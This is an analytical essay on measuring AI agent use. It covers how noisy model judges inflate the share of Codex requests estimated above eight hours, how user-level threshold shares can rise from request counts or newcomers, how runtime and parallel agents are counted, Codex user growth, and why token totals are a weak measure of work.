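### What judge error does to an eight-hour threshold

Even in a large sample, estimation errors that go up as often as down do not cancel in a count of tasks above a high threshold, although they do cancel in an average.

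In an invented population of requests, the true times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median is 30 minutes and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, so about two thirds of requests take between 11 and 82 minutes. Eight hours is 16 times the median. Since ln 16 = 2.77, eight hours is 2.77 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, and 0.28% of requests take longer.

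If a judge estimates the length of each request with an unbiased error that has a log standard deviation of 0.8, about two thirds of its estimates are within a factor of 2.2 of the truth. METR's judge appears to be no more accurate than this. The estimates have a log standard deviation of √(1² + 0.8²) = 1.28, so the eight-hour line is only 2.77 / 1.28 = 2.17 standard deviations above the median. As a result, 1.5% of requests are estimated to exceed eight hours, more than five times the true share. The correlation between the logs of the estimated and true times is 1 / 1.28 = 0.78.

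The estimated share of requests that take longer than eight hours is too high because far more requests fall just below eight hours than above it, so more are wrongly moved over the line than under it. Out of 100,000 requests, about 280 really take longer than eight hours. The judge puts about 1,520 over eight hours, but only about 180 of those really take that long.

A judge that doubles every real time but makes no random error would give 1.9%, even though its estimates have a correlation of 1 with the real times. With the random error added, the result is 5.2%, almost 19 times the true figure.

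Compression can offset the random error. If a judge has a compression exponent of 0.6, centred on the 30-minute median, and the same random error of 0.8, the spread of its estimates is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, the same as the spread of the true times. Its estimates therefore happen to give the correct share of requests above eight hours, 0.28%, but only about one in eight of the requests it places there is really that long.

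The last column shows the same judges run on a hypothetical later month in which people hand over bigger tasks and the true median has doubled to an hour.

| Judge | Log correlation | Share above 8 hours, median 30 minutes | Share above 8 hours, median 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.28% | 1.9% |
| Unbiased, random error of 0.8 | 0.78 | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| Doubles every time, no random error | 1.00 | 1.9% | 8.3% |
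| Doubles every time, random error of 0.8 | 0.78 | 5.2% | 14% |
| Compresses (0.6), random error of 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.28% | 0.92% |

The true share grows almost sevenfold, but the share measured by any of the flawed judges grows at most 4.4-fold. So in this model, a judge that makes the same errors every month can greatly overstate how common long requests are while understating how fast they are growing. This is somewhat reassuring for OpenAI, whose claim about growth is more prominent than its claim about the level.

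The trend in the estimates is reliable only if the errors stay the same, and they might not. New users may write vaguer requests or ask for kinds of work whose length is harder for the judge to estimate. If the random error rose from 0.8 to 1.2 while the true times didn't change, the reported share would rise from 1.5% to 3.8%. Without repeated checks against human times, that increase would be hard to distinguish from real growth.

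These distributions are invented, and real requests may have a fatter tail of very long tasks, in which case random error would inflate the share less. The example still shows that a reader can't judge from a correlation of 0.65, 0.78, or even 1 whether the share above eight hours is roughly right.

### Why the longest tasks are hardest to check

One remedy is to compare the judge's estimates with human times near the eight-hour line, but long tasks are rare in ordinary work. In the invented population, a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about three that take longer than eight hours, and a sample of 34 would most likely contain none. Whoever runs the check therefore has to seek out long tasks and find people who have done them without AI and recorded how long they took.

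Even METR, which has paid people for years to do such tasks, has few measured times. METR pointed out that in the suite it released in January 2026, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time. The rest had estimates. The earlier suite had measured times for six of its 14 long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, also found only a small set of benchmarks that report human completion times directly.

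Measured times for long tasks can also be too short. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the writer of one of METR's software tasks explains that METR let testers drop a task when they got stuck, in effect mostly stopped them at eight hours, and averaged only the successful attempts. Under those rules, a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours would get about the same measured time as one that takes them 1 to 100 hours, because the average includes only people who finish quickly.

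Nobody completed the contributor's task in METR's timed tests, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if that number was higher. The contributor trusts the tester and says they were both honest, but found the incentive uncomfortable. METR's data lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

These errors had little effect on METR's early results. When the contributor reran the analysis with only the measured tasks, the trend in time horizons hardly changed. One possible reason is that the estimated tasks were so hard that the AI models of the time failed them whatever their length. The errors can matter more once models start to solve the longest tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in early 2026. They are also a problem for anyone who wants to check a model judge against METR's long tasks, because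 this would mostly compare the judge's estimates with other estimates.

Liu and colleagues expect people's times to vary more on longer tasks, so one person's 20 hours is a weak guide to how long someone else would take. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI agents on long office tasks, shows one way to handle this variation. At least two of its 20 annotators did each task without AI models, and a third did it if the first two times differed substantially. The recorded time is the average of the two shortest valid attempts. These times could test a judge on documents and spreadsheets, which Codeforces problems and Jira tickets cannot do. However, they come from the quicker people in a group of junior workers, so they would need converting before they could calibrate a judge that estimates how long an experienced worker would take.

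Unaided times are also getting harder to collect. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to join its productivity study because they didn't want to work without AI, and that its time records were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

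## From single estimates to a headline share

Once a judge has estimated the length of every request in minutes, researchers have to combine thousands of estimates into a headline figure. For each month, Johnston and colleagues report the share of sampled users who sent at least one request above a given length.

| Users with at least one request estimated above | December 2025 | May 2026 | Growth |
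|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% | 2-fold |
| 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% | 12-fold |

OpenAI's post also reports that 80.6% of sampled users passed 30 minutes in May. The abstract gives the rise as "nearly tenfold", while the table shows a twelvefold rise. The abstract presumably counts from January, and a January share of about 2.7% would match its figure.

The sample is a random 0.1% of individual accounts (personal plans from Free to Pro) whose users let OpenAI train on their data. The data for February and March are partial. The paper doesn't give the sample size, but the December figure for eight hours must rest on very few people. At the start of February, OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* reported that more than a million developers had used Codex in the past month. A 0.1% sample of them would be about 1,000 people, and fewer after excluding business accounts and people who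 refuse training. If December's sample was about that size, 2.1% was 21 people. The 95% interval for that share would be 1.4% to 3.2%, so the growth to 25.6% could be anywhere from eightfold to eighteenfold. The increase is too large to be luck, but the exact multiple doesn't mean much.

### More requests can raise the share by themselves

Whether a user sends at least one request over eight hours in a month depends only on their largest request that month. Users who send more requests have more chances to send a large one. If each request independently has a chance p of exceeding eight hours, a user who sends n requests in a month has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of sending at least one that does.

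Suppose p is 0.1%, so that one request in a thousand is a day-long job.

- With 21 requests a month, the chance is 1 − 0.999^21 = 2.1%.
- With 296 requests a month, the chance is 1 − 0.999^296 = 25.6%.

Those are OpenAI's December and May shares, and no request is longer than before.

The example assumes that all users send the same number of requests, that every request has the same chance of being long, and that one long request doesn't make another more likely. The 0.1% is arbitrary. A different p gives different request counts, but the May count is always about 14 times the December count. The example shows how the share could have risen, but it isn't evidence that the share did rise that way.

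OpenAI's one-hour figures rule out the pure version. With 21 requests a month, a share of 35.4% means that about one request in 49 exceeded an hour. At that rate and 296 requests a month, 99.8% of users would have sent at least one, but the May figure was 70.2%. Real users differ, and both pairs of figures can fit if a minority sends most of the requests. But one model of this kind, in which usage follows a very lopsided gamma distribution, fits only if everyone sent about 25 times as many requests in May as in December. That is hard to believe, so day-long requests probably became more common.

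The one-hour result depends much more on how many requests each user makes. In the simple model, a 2.8-fold increase in requests per user would be enough to produce the rise from 35.4% to 70.2%. If requests per user doubled, one-hour requests became about 1.4 times as common as a share of all requests, and eight-hour requests about seven times as common. If requests per user tripled, one-hour requests became slightly rarer. The sevenfold growth in eight-hour requests may also sound more dramatic than it is. In the invented population used earlier to test judge error, the true share above eight hours grew almost sevenfold when the typical request doubled in length.

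OpenAI hasn't published the number of requests per user, but there are signs that it rose. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, reported OpenAI's claim that weekly users had more than tripled since early February while weekly tokens had grown fivefold. By those figures, tokens per user rose by as much as two thirds in a month, though longer requests could also explain the increase. OpenAI also doubled the rate limits on paid plans on 2 February and, according to Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users* (2026), reset everyone's usage limits in April to mark that milestone. People who had been hitting a limit could then send more requests of the same kind.

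### The missing trend per request

The paper doesn't report the monthly share of requests above eight hours, which would settle most of this. Its only chart of individual requests sorts them by position in the thread and covers just May 2026. The chart shows that people open threads with their biggest requests, but not whether those requests have grown since December.

Johnston and colleagues warn in an appendix that many users can use the model for a type of task that makes up only a small part of their activity. For task types, they chart the average user's mix of requests in the main text and put the share of users with at least one such request in the appendix. For task length, they publish only the share of users with at least one long request, though OpenAI must have the data for the mix too, since the judge rated individual turns going back to November 2025. The main text describes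 the rise from 2.1% to 25.6% as an increase in "the frequency at which users send more difficult prompts", but these figures don't measure how often users send them.

### Who entered the sample

Most people using Codex in May had not been using it in December. OpenAI opened Codex to the Free and Go plans on 2 February, at first for a limited time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said this would be two months (Willison 2026), but a later OpenAI help page still lists Codex in every ChatGPT plan, with varying limits. OpenAI released a Windows version of the app on 4 March. By June, Codex had more than five million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About 20% of them were knowledge workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers.

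The newcomers could raise or lower the share. People on a free plan run into limits sooner and may only be trying the product out, which would lower it. But someone who can't program may well ask for an entire application in one message, where a programmer would ask for one function at a time.

New users could account for the whole increase. Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June, so at most a fifth of May's users were already there at the start of the year. If the share among that fifth stayed at 2.1%, about 31% of the newcomers would have had to send a day-long request for the overall share to reach 25.6%. Knowledge workers alone could not account for the increase. Even if no knowledge workers had used Codex in December and all those using it in May had sent a day-long request, the share would have reached only about 22%. Both calculations use figures for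 all Codex users because OpenAI gives no such breakdown for the sample.

This is harder to untangle because the data are incomplete for the two months in which access widened. Complete data could have shown whether the share jumped in February, which would suggest an effect from the newcomers or the doubled limits, or rose smoothly, which would suggest otherwise. If some days are missing, each user has fewer recorded requests, and the share comes out too low. In the simple model, half a month of May's activity would give 13.7% instead of 25.6%.

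The consent rule also filters the sample. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Codex has separate controls for training on full environments, which the ordinary ChatGPT settings don't change. The paper doesn't specify which setting it used. People who work on confidential code are probably more likely to refuse, which would exclude some of the longest professional jobs. A constant bias would not affect the trend, but the mix of people who consent can change as quickly as the mix of people who sign up.

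### What one judge for every month settles

OpenAI can reply that it scored every month the same way. The paper describes one model and one prompt, and nothing suggests that either changed, so the increase can't come from the judge scoring similar work higher over time.

The reply doesn't address the effects of the number of requests or the newcomers, since even a perfect judge would give the same inflated trend. A constant judge can also distort the share more as usage grows, because each extra request is another chance for a false alarm. In the invented population from the previous section, 0.28% of requests really took more than eight hours, and an unbiased but noisy judge reported 1.5%. A user with 10 requests a month would have a 2.8% chance of sending at least one such request, but a 14% chance of being measured as having sent one. With 50 requests, the true chance is 13% and the measured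 chance is 53%.

### Summaries that separate the explanations

In this invented example, a provider starts with 1,000 users who each send 20 requests. One request in a thousand takes ten hours, and the rest take half an hour each. Three things could then happen.

- **More requests:** every user sends 300 requests a month, of the same kinds as before.
- **Bigger requests:** the users still send 20 each, but 1.5% of the requests now take ten hours.
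- **New users:** the original users change nothing, and 4,000 people join who also send 20 requests each, 1.9% of which take ten hours.

| | Users with at least one request above 8 hours | Share of requests above 8 hours | Share of total hours in those requests | Share of requests above 8 hours, original users only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| More requests | 26% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
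| Bigger requests | 26% | 1.5% | 23% | 1.5% |
| New users | 26% | 1.5% | 24% | 0.1% |

The threshold share is the same in all three cases. The share of requests stays at 0.1% if people only ask more often. The provider has to follow a fixed group of users to find out whether experienced users have become more ambitious or more ambitious people have joined.

The share of requests that are long-horizon is the easiest figure to publish, but it falls when people start sending many small corrections, even if they hand over as many big jobs as before. A few very active users can also dominate the total. Averaging each user's own share fixes the second problem, and Johnston and colleagues already average this way for task types.

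Small corrections hardly affect the share of total hours, which shows where most of the delegated work is. But this share depends heavily on the judge being right about the longest tasks, which are the hardest to check. One request estimated at 400 hours would count as much as 800 half-hour requests.

Following a fixed group excludes newcomers and shows whether the same people ask for more as models improve and they gain experience. *Atria Dawn* (2026), which describes how staff used AI while developing the system of that name, tracked 22 participants from 7 August to 4 September 2026 and charted agent actions per human prompt. The median shifted, and the spread between participants widened. Participants also estimated how long their own part of each task would have taken without AI. They could mark a task as infeasible without it, which is more sensible than requiring an estimate in hours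 for work that nobody would have attempted. However, a fixed group shrinks over time. Of the 1,000 or so people who may have been in OpenAI's December sample, only those who kept using Codex would still be there in May, and people who like a tool probably give it more to do.

The provider can also keep "at least one", which is easy to understand, and remove the effect of request counts. Every month, it draws a fixed number of requests, say ten, at random from each user and reports the share of users with at least one long request among them. This excludes users with fewer than ten requests, so the provider would have to report how many there were.

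Every column in the table would rise if users started putting a whole project into one message instead of twenty, even with no change in the amount of work. Total estimated hours per user would stay flat, so that total belongs next to whichever share a provider chooses.

A summary of the typical task can give a very different impression from a summary of the largest one. Anthropic estimated from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that the value of the typical task, judged against freelance job postings, rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. That is far less than twelvefold, but the two figures are compatible because they cover different products and Anthropic measured value instead of hours. They could also describe the same trend, because a small shift in the middle of a distribution can greatly change the share far out in the tail. In the population with a 30-minute median,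 making every request 25% longer nearly doubles the share above eight hours, from 0.28% to 0.54%.

### How the press retold it

The result is easy to misstate. Axios confused hours requested with hours saved, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* wrote that requests for tasks of eight or more hours had increased nearly tenfold, when the paper measured the share of users making such requests. The tenfold figure probably understates the growth in requests. If the share of users rose nearly tenfold and the number of users rose fivefold, the number of people sending such requests rose roughly fiftyfold, provided that individual accounts grew as fast as the total.

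Buteau made a more serious mistake in *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* by describing the figures as shares of tasks, with tasks over eight hours rising from 2.1% to 25.6%. That would mean about a quarter of everything people ask of Codex is more than a day's work. In the invented example, the same 26% of users corresponds to at most 1.5% of requests.

Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future* reported the result correctly. It wrote that sampled individual users had made at least one request above each threshold, repeated that the durations are model estimates based on data from people who allow training, and noted that the paper doesn't directly prove productivity gains. The Next Web, despite its slip, usefully pointed out that no independent third party had verified any of the usage figures.

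OpenAI's own post made the limits of the figure easy to miss. The summary near the top refers to "sampled individual users", but the section on task length opens with more than 70% of "users" asking for a task of over an hour. Readers learn only from the footnotes that the estimates are "directional rather than exact" and come from 0.1% of users. The post omits the training condition, which appears only in the paper.

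### Codex since May

Threshold shares for later months do not appear to be public, but user counts are. In July, 董 reported in the Chinese-language article *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that Codex and ChatGPT Work, a new agent mode for office workers, together had more than eight million weekly users. In the same week, OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app, reset everyone's usage limits and did not restore the five-hour usage cap it had removed earlier.

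Each of those changes would affect a new threshold share. The merger brings in people who never chose a coding tool, and looser limits allow more requests per person. An autumn figure would be comparable with May's 25.6% only if OpenAI also published requests per user and recalculated the share for accounts that were already active in May.

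## Runtime, parallel agents and user growth

A company can measure runtime and count users from its own logs, without a model judge. It still has to decide which minutes count as running and which people count as users, and a different choice can change the result severalfold.

### How OpenAI adds up runtime

Johnston and colleagues calculate the runtime of a turn by adding up the time the model took for each response and the gaps between responses, when the agent may be running a test or reading a file. They leave out any gap longer than 30 minutes, because the agent has usually paused or is waiting for its user. A person's daily runtime is the total for all the turns they started that day, so two agents working side by side for an hour count as two hours. The measure excludes turns from automated batch scripts and accounts that were inactive that day.

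On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of turns in an average day. That is roughly three agents running around the clock, but nine agents running through an eight-hour workday would give nearly the same total. A turn's full runtime counts toward the day it began, so one that runs from Friday evening to Sunday morning adds about 36 hours to Friday and none to Saturday. Averaging over several days evens this out.

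The 99th percentile had risen by nearly 88% since 7 April, so it was about 38 hours then. Lower percentiles inside OpenAI grew by a larger percentage. Outside the company, runtime was much lower, and the median user ran Codex only intermittently. The 99th percentile there rose by about 25% for users on business plans and 50% for those on personal plans.

OpenAI's November report on research acceleration has the closest thing to a newer figure: 5.7 agent workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. This figure can't extend the June series because it covers only researchers and appears to be an average, which a few very heavy users can pull far above the median.

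### Agents in parallel

Johnston and colleagues measure concurrency by counting how many turns a user has running at the same moment in different threads, ignoring overlaps of 30 seconds or less. They record each user's peak for the week before 11 June. By this measure, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of organizational users never ran two agents at once, and most of the rest peaked at two. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users ran one agent at a time, and 28.6% reached five or more.

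A weekly peak can overstate how much people run agents in parallel, because someone whose two agents overlapped once for 31 seconds counts the same as someone who ran two all week.

Another OpenAI figure from the same month is hard to reconcile with these. According to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, an OpenAI report found that more than 60% of users ran more than one Codex task at once at some point during the day. This daily share could exceed the weekly share of about 35% because heavy users make up more of any single day's users than of a week's. If the parallel users worked that way six days a week and everyone else used Codex two days a week, just over 60% of a given day's users would be running agents in parallel. These are strong assumptions, so the two analyses may instead define a task differently.

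### How long Claude Code runs in one turn

Anthropic instead measures the elapsed time of a single turn. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Latent Space read the chart as showing a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

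So the headline growth concerns one turn in a thousand. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the June study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns, so a turn this long occurs roughly once in 250 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* captioned the chart as showing the longest "work sessions", which makes it sound as if the chart measures whole sessions rather than single turns.

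OpenAI reports hours per day and Anthropic reports minutes per turn, so one figure can't be used to check the other. The median OpenAI employee's 2.5 hours a day could be 200 turns of 45 seconds or five turns of half an hour.

Jellyfish Research is part of a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. In spring 2026, it found that its customers' Claude Code turns had a median length of one minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is twice Anthropic's, but Jellyfish's customers are companies rather than all Claude Code users, and Jellyfish rounds every turn up by as much as a minute.

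The data also show a jump that doesn't appear in Anthropic's smooth curve. When Claude Opus 4.7 arrived, the longest turns with that model spiked above 150 minutes before settling near 90. The spike may partly reflect who switched first, because Jellyfish charts each model separately and the first people to switch to a new model probably have the most ambitious jobs waiting.

Anthropic's June study counts actions, such as reading a file or running a command, rather than extending the series of turn lengths. It finds about ten actions per user prompt on average. About 2% of sessions average more than 100 actions per prompt, and one in 2,300 averages more than 500. A faster model doesn't change the number of actions, but an agent that works in smaller steps raises it.

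### Slow models, long tests and stuck agents

A faster model shortens only the part of a turn spent generating output. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times faster, so a turn with 20 minutes of output and 10 minutes of tests falls from 30 minutes to 18. Congestion lengthens turns by slowing responses. 董 reported that in the 48 hours after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, traffic was about double the previous peak. If responses slowed down, Codex's measured runtime would have risen even if the work stayed the same.

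OpenAI's 30-minute rule counts a silent test run in full if it takes 29 minutes and not at all if it takes 31. A team that speeds up its tests from 35 minutes to 25 therefore adds 25 minutes of measured runtime each time an agent runs them. In a small sample of very long turns, Jellyfish found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that only checked a job every ten minutes. OpenAI's rule would drop the first agent's wait if the agent stayed silent, but it would count the second agent's time for as long as it kept checking, since none of its gaps reaches 30 minutes. Anthropic's clock would include both.

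A stuck agent that keeps retrying also adds runtime until somebody notices. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 user interruptions, and 17% were because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". So some of the longest turns are long because something went wrong. In Jellyfish's data, the longest turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved code changes) as the shortest group but ran dozens of times longer, so they probably yielded fewer commits per hour. Jellyfish calls long-running agents more productive based on the total number of commits.

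### Agent hours, clock hours and attention

In this invented example, an engineer at a shipping company uses four agents in one day.

- **Agent A** rewrites a report from 9:00 to 11:00.
- **Agent B** works on a database from 9:30 to 12:30, including a silent 50-minute wait for a build server.
- **Agent C** starts at 10:00 and retries a failing login until she stops it at 10:45.
- **Agent D** checks a data feed every ten minutes from 22:00 to 6:00 and finds nothing.

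She spends 25 minutes writing instructions, 5 minutes working out what happened to agent C, and 50 minutes reviewing the results of A and B.

| What is measured | Total |
|---|---|
| Clock time with at least one agent running | 11 h 30 min |
| Agent hours, all elapsed time | 13 h 45 min |
| Agent hours, OpenAI's rule | 12 h 55 min |
| Agent hours on the two jobs she kept | 4 h 10 min |
| Her own attention | 1 h 20 min |

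Her peak concurrency is three. Under OpenAI's rule, her total is 1.6 eight-hour agent workdays, and about 60% of that is time agent D spent without finding anything. Dividing agent hours by the hours of her attention gives a ratio of nearly ten. Without agent D, the ratio would have been under four, and she would have had the same two finished jobs.

Human attention is the hardest of these to log. Jellyfish estimates the share of each turn in which a human was involved, and classes 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision. But its cut-off for "low" is 30%, which allows 36 minutes of involvement in a two-hour turn. Axios found a growing number of power users who said that supervising several agents left them mentally fried.

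### Twenty hours a week

In its June study, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code users "now spend an average of 20 hours per week using the tool". Anthropic specifies in a footnote that this is runtime, meaning the hours in which Claude Code was actively running, not hands-on time. The opening section wrongly treated it as people's own time.

Anthropic doesn't explain whether two sessions running at once count once or twice, or who counts as a user. It is also unclear whether the figure includes automated use. The study itself leaves out "headless" runs, in which a script or a single command starts Claude Code without a conversation, but Anthropic says non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity.

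The turn lengths suggest that 20 hours a week can't be typical of interactive use. If turn lengths are log-normal, with a median of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 42 minutes, the average turn lasts about 105 seconds. Twenty hours a week would then take nearly 700 turns, or about 140 every working day. Some developers may manage that, but it is a lot for an average user.

More likely, automated runs or a small group of very heavy users pull up the average. If one user in ten kept a single agent running all 168 hours of the week, the other nine could average 3.5 hours each and the overall average would still be about 20. Even at OpenAI, where use is unusually heavy, the median employee's 2.5 hours a day add up to only 12.5 over a five-day week.

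Measures of human time are much lower. In September, people spent 27 minutes a day in Claude on the days they used it, according to Apptopia data in Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*. That is about three hours a week for a daily user. The data cover the general Claude assistant, so they don't show how long developers spend with Claude Code.

### How fast Codex grew

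Johnston and colleagues report that weekly users grew "more than fivefold" from 1 January to 1 June 2026. On 2 June, OpenAI reported more than sixfold growth since the desktop app launched in February. Huxiu's Chinese-language article *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) reported growth of 730%, from about 600,000 users at the start of the year to five million. An eightfold rise since January would fit all three figures, since it is also "more than fivefold". If the rise was only about fivefold, growth since February could be larger only if the number of users fell in between. From early April, when there were three million users, growth was only about two thirds.

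Later counts are much higher, but they include a second product.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | about 600,000 | Codex |
| Early June | over 5 million | Codex |
| Mid-July | over 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Late August | 20 million | Disputed |
| End of September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

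The July milestone of 10 million comes from 鲍, in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, and the September count from Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports two figures for August. OpenAI's head of Codex said Codex had 20 million users, while internal data obtained by CNBC showed about 20 million for the company's coding and work agents combined. Outsiders can't tell from these counts how much of the sevenfold rise since June is Codex.

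The same Huxiu article cites a tracking firm, TickerTrends, which estimated that Codex grew 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August. According to OpenAI's own milestones, the combined count doubled between 21 July and late August. The periods only partly overlap, but the firm is probably tracking something other than weekly users.

### What counts as adoption

The number of Codex users was multiplying, but fewer than 1% of active individual users and 17.3% of organizational users had used it in the 28 days before Johnston and colleagues' cut-off. These shares can be small despite rapid growth because they are percentages of everyone active on either ChatGPT or Codex. Codex's five million users were only about 0.5% of ChatGPT's 900 million or more weekly users. By the end of September, there were 35 million agent users, a count that now included ChatGPT Work, or 2.9% of 1.2 billion users.

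Codex's share also depends on the total number of ChatGPT users. Kantrowitz reported in *OpenAI* that ChatGPT went from one billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in about two months. If the number of Codex users had stayed constant, Codex's share would have fallen by a sixth. The 17.3% for organizations includes users at companies that have rolled out Codex and at others that may not allow it. If half the users worked for companies that didn't allow it, adoption among the other half would be about 35%.

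Counting users over a longer period also gives a larger number. In early February, OpenAI said more than a million developers had used Codex in the past month, while it had fewer than a million weekly users. Google and Meta publish monthly user counts for their assistants, so TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warned against comparing those figures directly with ChatGPT's billion weekly users.

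New apps and free access brought in people who might never have installed a command-line tool. OpenAI launched the Mac app and opened Codex to free accounts on the same day in February, so the growth curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

The chart that splits growth between developers and other users may also overstate that growth. According to its caption, Johnston and colleagues labelled users by their requests in the 30 days before 11 June. If that is literally true, anyone who stopped making requests before mid-May has no label and is missing from the earlier months too, which would make the starting base too small. But for another chart they describe a label that can change from day to day, so the caption may just be loosely worded.

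Employers can raise adoption without changing what workers would choose on their own. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams, Codex's share of AI output rose from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month. At the time, the company was promoting Codex through training sessions and regular feedback rounds, and its staff face no usage limits. Nearly everyone at OpenAI now uses Codex, but that doesn't show how many would have started without the promotion.

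Default settings can have a similar effect. In September, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on personal agents that act without a prompt. They are on by default for Enterprise customers, at no extra cost until 13 January 2027, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

OpenAI also plans to merge ChatGPT's Work mode into ordinary chat while keeping Codex separate, BusinessToday reported in November in *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*. Until now, a person became an agent user by choosing an agent product. After the merger, someone who asks an ordinary chat for a presentation might count as one. OpenAI will also have to decide whether to count someone as an active user in a week when their dot sorts their email but they never open ChatGPT.

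## Why token counts are a weak measure of work

Providers also report AI use in tokens, which their billing systems count exactly. Unlike a user count, a token total gives heavy users more weight. But an agent can use millions of tokens on a small job, mostly by rereading the same text.

### What a total can include

Input tokens are everything a model reads before it responds: the provider's standing instructions, the user's message, the conversation so far, and any files or test results an agent has fetched. Output tokens are everything the model generates, including the commands an agent sends to its tools. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Users often can't see this text, but providers usually bill it as output.

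Some of the input is cached, meaning the provider recently processed the same text, stored the result and charges less to reuse it.

A token total can count reasoning twice if it adds reasoning tokens to an output count that already includes them. If a log lists 8,000 output tokens, 5,000 of which are reasoning tokens, the model generated 8,000 tokens, not 13,000. *WorkFactory* (2026), which turns professional requests into training tasks for agents, avoids this error by pricing input, cached input and output separately, with no extra charge for reasoning. It also excludes runs that ended in a technical error. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a company that calculated its costs this way would miss the tokens used in crashed runs.

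*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested how the wording of a coding task affects an agent's spending, and its results show how unequal the token categories are. It ran the agents at several levels of thinking effort, a setting for how much the model reasons, and priced the tokens at Kimi K3's list prices.

| | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, low effort | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
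| Share of cost, low effort | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |
| Share of tokens, maximum effort | 3.1% | 94.4% | 2.5% |
| Share of cost, maximum effort | 12.3% | 37.6% | 50.0% |

These shares imply that a fresh input token costs ten times as much as a cached one, and an output token fifty times as much. If a set of low-effort runs used 100 million tokens in all, a provider could correctly report that total, about 10 million by leaving out cached input, or 3.6 million by counting only output.

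### How re-reading adds up

A language model retains nothing between the steps of a job, so the agent software resends the whole record at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of commands and results. The agent reads 20,000 tokens at the first step, 22,000 at the second and 118,000 at the fiftieth. Over n steps, it reads a total of 20,000n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

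- **50 steps:** 1,000,000 + 2,450,000 = 3.45 million tokens
- **100 steps:** 2,000,000 + 9,900,000 = 11.9 million tokens

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so an agent reads 3.4 times as many tokens on a job with twice as many steps. At this rate, the invented accountant's agent would have needed only about 40 steps to read its 2.4 million tokens.

To compare tokens with cost, suppose the agent writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step, the cache always works, and the three kinds of token have the relative prices implied by the Kimi K3 figures.

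| | 50 steps | 100 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different text the agent read | 118,000 | 218,000 | 1.8-fold |
| All tokens it read | 3.45 million | 11.9 million | 3.4-fold |
| Tokens it wrote | 25,000 | 50,000 | 2-fold |
| Cost, as a multiple of the price of a million fresh input tokens | 0.58 | 1.64 | 2.8-fold |

In the longer run, 98% of what the agent read was repeated text. The agent did 1.8 to 3.4 times as much as in the shorter run, depending on the row of the table, and no row shows whether it finished the job.

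The cache doesn't always work, however. Providers keep stored text for a limited time, so when a user takes two hours to answer a question, the agent's next step may read the whole record at full price, which raises the bill but not the token total.

### Other ways to use more tokens for the same work

Retries use more tokens the later they happen. With the numbers above, an agent that reruns a failed test reads 20,000 tokens at the start of a job and 220,000 after a hundred steps. An agent that abandons a job after 50 steps and starts over adds 3.45 million tokens to the total.

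**Subagents**, which a main agent starts to handle parts of a job, can raise or lower the total. If four subagents divide the hundred steps equally and each starts with its own 20,000 tokens, together they read 4.4 million tokens instead of 11.9 million, not counting the main agent. If each needs ten extra steps to find the same files, they read about 7.6 million. If all four attempt the whole job so that the user can pick the best result, they read 47.6 million.

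A wordier model's extra tokens count once as output and again as input at every later step. A hundred-step job reads 16.9 million tokens if each step adds 3,000 tokens, 42% more than if each step adds 2,000.

A new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, changes the token count of the same text. If it produces 20% more tokens, the bill also rises by 20% unless the provider lowers its price per token.

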